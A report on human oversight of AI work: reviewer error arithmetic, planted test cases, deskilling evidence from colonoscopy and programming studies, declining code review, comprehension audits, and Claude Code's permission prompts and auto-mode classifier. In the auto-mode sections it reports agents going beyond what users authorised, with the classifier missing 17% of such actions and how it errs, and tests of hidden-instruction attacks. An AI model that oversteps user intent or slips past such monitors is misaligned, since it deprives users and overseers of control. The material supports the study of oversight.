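Suppose an AI gives 1,000 yes-or-no suggestions and 40 are wrong. A reviewer accepts 950 and reverses 50. Reversing a wrong suggestion corrects a mistake, but reversing a right one creates a mistake. If c is the number of AI mistakes that the reviewer catches, then

mistakes left = (40 − c) + (50 − c) = 90 − 2c

The result depends on which suggestions the reviewer reverses:

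| Assumption | AI mistakes caught | Right suggestions reversed | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals are random | 2 | 48 | 86 |
| Half of the reversals are correct | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| The reviewer notices every AI mistake | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Without the reviewer there would be 40 mistakes, so the reviewer has to catch 25 of them (63%) to avoid making the results worse. If the reviewer caught a fifth of the 40, roughly the share that assisted committees caught on the much harder questions of Shi and colleagues, the results would contain 74 mistakes. The acceptance rate is 95% in every row, so a manager cannot use it to tell a careful reviewer from one who clicks at random.

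### Planted test cases

A manager can measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches by planting cases with known answers. Airports already do this with software that inserts an image of a weapon or explosive into a scan of a traveller's bag, displays a message that it was a test if the screener spots it, and keeps a monthly score. Screeners whose scores fall too low have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar audit for hospitals. A moderation platform could also use planted violations to correct its own audits. If auditors find 70% of the planted violations, the platform can estimate the total number of real ones by dividing the number the auditors find by 0.7.

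Planted cases may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding test screens with planted letters raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms. But when students searched for both T and O and only one was planted, they became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that the test screens drew their gaze towards shapes like the planted letter but did not make their search more thorough.

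This limits what planted cases can do for moderation. They can remind reviewers to look for familiar kinds of mistake, but nobody can plant an insult that the platform doesn't yet know about. They also take up time. Becker and colleagues added 50 test screens to every 150 or 250 real ones. Even at the lower rate, 5,000 of a platform's 30,000 daily reviews would be tests. Measuring performance takes far fewer, and the hospital study used only 100 images in nine months.

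The evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not help readers detect more cancers than having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the tendency, which is a reason to doubt that Naito's deliberately slow approval screens would be enough.

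### Holding reviewers accountable

Dratsch suggests that people rely less on AI when they feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study, but that study did not test this. The nearest experimental evidence concerns rewards and comes from *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than common ones, but how often a target appeared still influenced them more than the reward did.

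A bonus for catching the AI's mistakes could therefore help, but could also encourage reviewers to reverse too many correct decisions. In the example of 1,000 suggestions, a reviewer who reversed everything would catch all 40 mistakes and create 960 new ones. A fair score has to count both missed mistakes and wrong reversals, so the planted cases should include correct AI decisions as well as wrong ones.

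## Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who can correct the AI's mistakes today may be unable to do so in five years. Experienced reviewers can get worse through lack of practice, and newcomers may never become good because AI does the work they would have learned from. Both are forms of deskilling. An organisation can also lose skill by dismissing reviewers whose judgement is as good as ever. Practice may counteract deskilling, but it can't help a platform that has closed its review team.

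### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Monitoring a process doesn't maintain the skills needed to take it over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long time spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. New operators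 can't learn it in a classroom alone, since they need to apply it and see the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most operator training. She also argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. An operator who steps in during an emergency must first find out the plant's current state, which someone running it by hand would already know. Moderators may depend on easy cases in a similar way. A moderator who reads hundreds of harmless jokes a day knows how teenagers currently tease each other, which helps them judge whether an ambiguous post is bullying.

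The comparison is limited because the remaining moderators still judge cases all day. They seem more likely to lose their sense of what ordinary posts look like than to forget how to judge. Bainbridge's argument also doesn't predict how quickly skill fades, so researchers have to measure it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

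Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

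The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that doctors may have been tired or hurried. His objection is weakened by the fact that this count leaves out screening examinations. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. But patients from the waiting list may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

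A change in patients would also explain why doctors did no better than before even when the AI was on. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before the centres had AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Another possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. The centre with the highest initial rate also had the largest drop.

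Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. An earlier eye-tracking study, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the software's marks may search less thoroughly on days without them. That would still harm patients, but a habit is probably easier to reverse than a lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

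### Later results

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
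|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, but the gain did not clearly last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

This is evidence against lasting deskilling, but it doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit. However, the inexperienced doctors were gaining experience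 throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others did not change significantly. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a critical letter, notes that doctors in this study found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it, and suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. Patients were not randomly assigned, so those examined with and without AI may also have differed. A rising detection rate can still hide a decline in the most important part of the skill, finding large adenomas and cancers.

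*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The Norwegian and Japanese results count against a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors, which remains unproven.

### Learning a skill with AI

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

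According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

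Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
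| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people who asked the AI for explanations or about concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. People who asked only about concepts had to fix their own errors, but they were nearly as fast as those who had the AI do everything.

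These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. More curious programmers may have asked more questions and would have learned more anyway, so the result doesn't prove that telling people to ask for explanations would help. Participants were also told to finish as fast as possible, which discourages learning, and they took the quiz immediately after the tasks. Current coding agents do far more of the work than this assistant, which ran on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning further because people spend less time thinking about what to ask.

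*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports similar evidence from interviews with 13 junior developers. Most said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. Some set themselves rules to guard against this, such as never using a function without understanding the reason for it. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors no longer took basic questions about syntax or methods to senior colleagues. This saves the seniors time, but they may take longer to notice when a junior has misunderstood something.

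### What is known about moderators

The claim that moderators lose their skill is based on evidence from these other occupations. Platforms don't have to publish how accurate their moderators are, so outsiders can't check whether moderators have become less accurate since automation.

The loss of skilled people is better documented. Layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of moderation workers (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). Such losses are immediate but slow to reverse, since Meta can take a couple of months to train expert reviewers on a single new rule.

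The remaining moderators could plausibly become less skilled too. A new moderator can learn a rule on clear cases, where a supervisor can explain the right answer, before moving on to ambiguous ones. If AI settles the clear cases, newcomers start with posts on which even experts disagree. The effect may stay hidden for years because the experienced staff learned before the change. If a fifth of them leave each year, about half will remain after three years but only a tenth after ten.

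The work can also become more distressing. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cases are disturbing, and AI settles 800 cases, including 50 of the disturbing ones. The share of disturbing cases in the human queue rises from 10% to 25%. The effect depends on which cases the AI takes over. TikTok, for example, says its staff now watch far fewer graphic videos. Where the work does become more distressing, experienced reviewers may leave sooner, which would add to the loss of skill.

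Automation also reduces the supply of human judgements for training and testing the software. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) describes moderators who spent years viewing the worst material on social media without anyone telling them why, and whose work trained the AI. Once they leave, fewer people produce new labels, and those who remain mostly label the doubtful cases that the AI passes on. People then rarely correct the software's decisions in cases where its confidence is high.

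For training, the quality of labels may matter more than the number, since Meta's researchers got good results from a few hundred expert labels. Testing needs many labels as well as skilled people. When violations are rare, even a small decline in the auditors' skill can make the measurement useless. On the platform in the running example, a sample of 1,000 dismissed cases contains about three violations. If the auditors find those but also mistake 1% of the harmless cases for violations, they will report about 13, and the platform will think it misses four times as many violations as it does.

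### Why some loss of skill may not matter

People have given up many skills without regret, such as the arithmetic they now do on a calculator. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves some of the searching to AI can concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

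If the AI is nearly always available, reviewers' performance with it matters most. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals in which AI raised adenoma detection whatever the doctor's skill. That gain could justify a small loss of unaided skill. Moderators likewise don't need to memorise every banned symbol if software recognises them reliably, but they still need to be able to tell a threat from a quotation of one, because they have to check the software's judgements on that.

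Reviewers can also learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could account for the result. In Norway, inexperienced doctors did not keep a clear benefit. Still, software that marks a growth immediately shows the trainee what to look for. A moderation model teaches less if it only gives a verdict, but it could also explain a rule and let the newcomer try the next case alone.

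Reviewers may improve if they see only hard cases. A moderator who judges 200 posts a day, 20 of them ambiguous, might judge 100 ambiguous posts a day once AI handles the clear ones, which is five times as much practice on hard cases. But practice improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy result, but a moderator may never hear what happened to a disputed post. Seeing only hard cases is therefore most likely to help where the platform tells reviewers how experts or an appeals body decided the same cases.

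### Remedies

Regular work without AI is the most obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. The Polish study does not support this remedy. Nearly half of the examinations it counted after AI arrived were done without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. If the fall reflected lost skill, frequent unaided work did not prevent it, and if the fall had another cause, the study gives no reason to introduce unaided work. Unaided work may need feedback to be effective, such as a second doctor checking for missed growths.

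Moderators could get some of this practice from the platform's audits. In the running example, the monthly sample of 31,000 dismissed cases takes 3.5% of moderators' time, with each reviewing about seven cases a day. The sample provides independent labels and keeps moderators familiar with ordinary posts. But only 0.3% of these cases are violations, so each moderator would see one about every 48 working days. To give them enough practice with violations, the platform would have to add posts that the software removed and old cases with known answers.

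Managers also have to make sure that people assigned to work without AI don't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of this group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. Moderators with quotas would be similarly tempted.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study of airline pilots as evidence that too much automation reduces manual flying skill. The study supports keeping pilots in practice, but it doesn't establish how much manual flying they need, and controlling an aircraft is a different skill from interpreting a post.

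Simulation is cheaper for moderators than for pilots, because moderators can practise on a set of old posts with agreed answers. New staff could work through the clear cases that AI now handles and get an explanation after each one. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for emergencies has to teach general strategies. For moderators, that could mean practising how to investigate an unfamiliar phrase or when to ask a local expert. The set of posts also needs regular updates as slang and policies change.

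Rotation would move reviewers between the difficult queue, audits and training newcomers. It could preserve a wider range of skills and give people a break from distressing material. None of the colonoscopy or programming studies tested rotation, so the case for it is mostly common sense. It also reduces efficiency somewhat, because people who change tasks need time to readjust.

Certification can detect a loss of skill even if it doesn't prevent one. Bodkin and colleagues note that regulations already certify people's knowledge in fields such as nuclear power and drug manufacturing. For AI research, they propose that staff explain their work to independent auditors without AI help, and that the work stop if they can't. A platform could require moderators to pass a regular test on fresh cases without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals track performance with and without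 AI separately. A platform that did the same could see whether its reviewers were getting worse while the combined results still looked good. The test needs cases on which experts agree, so it would be less useful for measuring skill on the most disputed posts.

All of these remedies take time away from the queue, so a platform that automates review to save money has a reason to cut them first, particularly while its experienced staff are still there and the loss of skill isn't yet visible.

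## Human review of AI-written code and AI agents

AI companies now have trouble checking the work of their own AI. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits until February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code by itself. In October 2026, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* put the share at 90%.

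The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median estimate among research staff it polled in March was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. But the amount of code is the right measure of reviewers' workload, because someone has to read it. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much with the same care.

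People are also supervising larger pieces of work. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding the result.

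Anthropic warned in June that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development". The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that it already has. With a bottleneck, unreviewed code has to wait. The greater danger is that people approve code they haven't read, and there are signs of this. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

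### Code review on GitHub

Outsiders can't see how carefully AI companies review their internal code, but they can study open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A programmer proposes a change, others can comment on individual lines, and someone with permission merges it into the project. Bodkin and colleagues analysed these changes at 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents came into use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

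The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. Contributors who left traces of AI use increased their output by 202%, and the others by 132%. By the end of this period, 17% of changes carried such traces. The true share of AI-assisted changes is higher, because some tools leave no traces.

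People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, the same as before. They reviewed somewhat fewer of the AI-assisted changes, but that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes. The clear exception is 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024. By 2026 they reviewed under 30%, or about 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout. The researchers call the accounts "fleet operators" and associate them with automation, but selected them by volume alone, so some of the work may not involve AI.

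These accounts matter more than they used to because they submit a larger share of all changes. The monthly figures for March of each year show the effect:

| | Merged, 2024 | Reviewed by a person | Merged, 2026 | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 17,417 | 78% | 35,446 | 79% |
| AI detected | 0 | – | 5,800 | 72% |
| High-volume accounts | 745 | 48% | 5,760 | 24% |
| All changes | 18,162 | 77% | 47,006 | 72% |

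The overall review rate fell by only five percentage points, but the number of unreviewed changes more than tripled, from about 4,200 to 13,400, partly because more projects were active in 2026.

Reviewers' comments per line of code fell much more sharply than the review rate. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for AI-assisted ones.

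A change counts as reviewed if one person other than its author submits a review, so the review rate can stay high while scrutiny declines. Many projects require such a review before merging a change, but a reviewer can meet that requirement by glancing at 3,000 lines and approving them.

Reviewers appear to write about as many comments as before but spread them over far more code. If the amount of code is 2.83 times what it was and the comment rate is 36% to 46% of what it was, the number of comments is 1.0 to 1.3 times what it was. This estimate is rough because it combines a median for regular contributors with averages for all reviewed changes, but it is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of attention and nearly three times as much code to read.

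Reviewers may leave fewer comments per line even when they read just as carefully. Better code gives them less to criticise, and AI review tools may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out. AI may also make changes longer by adding tests or generated files, which lowers the rate even if reviewers write the same number of comments. The researchers counted only comments attached to particular lines, so they missed remarks in a reviewer's summary. They treat a falling comment rate as a reason to look more closely, and suggest that AI companies also measure how long staff spend inspecting an agent's output.

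Better AI code is a weaker explanation for the decline in comments on changes without detected AI use, although some of those changes probably did involve AI. Overloaded reviewers may also have become less thorough with all code, including code written by people.

### Examining the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. The auditors might choose an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it first, then question the people who directed the work and accepted the result, regardless of how much of the work AI did.

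The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. It takes place at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They don't all have to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer on each important aspect. The depth required depends on the subject:

| Understanding required | Subjects |
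|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why the AI model itself behaves as it does |

The last row reflects the state of the science, since nobody can yet fully explain a large model's behaviour.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important parts, or for knowledge lost when a colleague left. A team fails if it has a significant gap in something important. It must then stop developing the work, and the company suspends releases that depend on it, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a department loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions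 stay in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work stops until it does, so a team gains nothing by stalling. Individuals aren't punished, which is meant to encourage them to be honest.

In an invented example, a team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically passes on the best result. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. It actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails. A person had reviewed every change involved, so the review rate would not have revealed the problem.

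The meetings take little of the company's time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 150 hours of staff time and 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 7 and 45 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' initial training. If 10% of a company's projects would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If 5% would, the chance is 68%.

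The larger burden is the time staff need to understand what they release. If an engineer now produces eight times as much code, learning it well enough to pass an audit could use up much of the time AI saved. The audits would limit output to what people can understand, much as Naito's caps limit it to what people can check. This limit is the purpose of the proposal, but it gives any company that adopts the proposal alone a reason to make the audits easier.

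Auditors' independence is difficult to secure. Managers with a release date to meet may put pressure on internal auditors, and outside auditors may depend on the company for income or access. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues suggest is a law requiring audits by someone the company doesn't choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither has agreed to let them test what staff understand. Few outside organisations have the expertise, and they have few leading AI companies to work with.

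A team that passes the audit might still miss the AI's mistakes. In the paper's other invented example, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer's reasons for discarding the first are flawed, but the team passes because it understands what it did. The audit tests comprehension, and the paper treats poor scientific judgement as a separate problem. People who understand a system can overlook a subtle fault in it, especially in thousands of lines of code they didn't write.

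The prospect of an audit could make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But no AI company has yet tried these audits, and the proposed pilot would not show whether they work. If it found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the auditors asked the wrong questions. A more informative pilot would also include planted faults in the code, to test whether teams that pass the audit find more of them than teams that fail.

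### When an agent keeps asking permission

An agent can do damage before anyone reviews its finished code, for example by deleting files or sending private data to an outside website. Claude Code therefore used to ask its user for permission, by default, before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

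An agent's repeated requests to run commands encourage people to approve by reflex, because one click ends the interruption, while refusing means working out what the command does and what the agent should do instead. Dangerous commands are also easy to miss because they are rare, like weapons in baggage searches.

Most of the requests probably deserve approval, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they push back in other situations. But plans are partly a matter of taste, so a user may reject a safe one.

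An experiment with planted commands gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

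Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but people who approve without reading also get through more requests, so the later group may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session. They also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. Programmers may pay more attention when their own files are at risk, so the 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of what they would catch.

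### How experienced users supervise agents

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions than new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong.

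Watching an agent work may well be a better use of attention than approving each request, because a series of steps can reveal a problem that no single request does. But the figures don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments. These users may give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something, and users can't interrupt an agent that works while they sleep.

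Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Without automated review, these users would often have had no review at all.

### What replaced step-by-step approval

Anthropic introduced an automated alternative called auto mode in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for most subscribers in August. Auto mode triages the agent's actions. The agent can freely read files and edit those in the user's project, because the user can inspect and undo the edits. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is also a language model.

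The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking, then a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and prompts the user.

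In tests Anthropic described before auto mode became the default, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

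Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if such changes are few enough for people to give each one the time it needs. It won't help if a company labels so much work high-stakes that its engineers are soon approving dozens of requests a day again.

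### Defects and accidents

Less human review does not necessarily lead to worse results. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that was at least as bad as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

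This comparison favours automated review but has several weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. A model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm will be lower even if auto mode prevents no harm. The number of harmful sessions per thousand sessions in each mode would be a better measure.

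Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. None succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with permission checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode.

The evidence on the quality of finished code is mixed. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree. Anthropic also reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago. The company sees this as evidence that the code works, but staff who had stopped checking would also make fewer corrections. There is more concrete evidence from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated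 that this would have taken a person four years, so AI can also remove defects that people never had time to fix.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects, which found that participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. The study predates AI-written code, and well-reviewed code may have had fewer defects for reasons other than review.

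Automated review can make up for some of the lost human attention. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. People had missed these bugs, so the result shows that AI review adds something to human review, but not that AI could replace it, because the analysis left out bugs that people caught and AI might have missed.

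A third is also small compared with the growth in code. If Claude's code has as many bugs per line as human code and people catch the same share as before, eight times as much code as in 2024 would put eight times as many bugs into use. Automated review that caught a third of them would still leave 5.3 times as many. The real increase may be smaller, since some of the extra lines are tests and tools that customers never use. But to keep the number of bugs from rising, AI-written code and automated review together would have to reduce bugs per line by seven-eighths, and by more if human reviewers pay less attention to each line.

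## What the evidence means for scalable oversight methods

A company that can't read everything its models produce can hire more reviewers or help its existing reviewers do more. Most scalable oversight methods take the second approach. Researchers designed them mainly for work that is too difficult to judge, not work that is too plentiful, and Jain and colleagues prefer the name "amplified oversight" because "scalable" could refer to either problem. A method that helps someone judge one answer well in 20 minutes solves a volume problem only if something else picks out the few answers that deserve that time. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

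### AI critiques of AI answers

A critic model points out possible flaws in an answer, so a person only has to judge whether they are real, not find them. People using OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) still did not do better than the model alone.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version with several levels. A critique compares two answers, a second-level critique compares two critiques, and so on, in the hope that each level is easier to judge than the one below. They recruited 32 graduates and gave them hard maths questions from Chinese school exams. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, was better at these questions than they were:

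| What people saw | People correct | AI correct at the same step | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 43.8% | 63.3% | 23 |
| Two AI answers | 68.8% | 61.7% | 25 |
| Answers and AI critiques | 70.3% | 64.1% | 21 |
| Answers and two levels of critique | 65.6% | – | 23 |

People who saw the AI's answers did better than either they or the AI had done alone. The critiques added little. The percentages are consistent with a set of 64 questions, which would mean that the number of correct answers rose by one with the first level of critique and fell by three with the second. Differences that small could easily be chance.

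Critiques also didn't save much time. At 20 minutes per question, a reviewer can review 24 questions in an eight-hour day. The method assumes that people can tell a sound criticism from one that is merely plausible on a problem they can't solve themselves. Qwen2.5 is well behind current models, whose critiques may be more accurate but also more persuasive when wrong.

### Debate before a human judge

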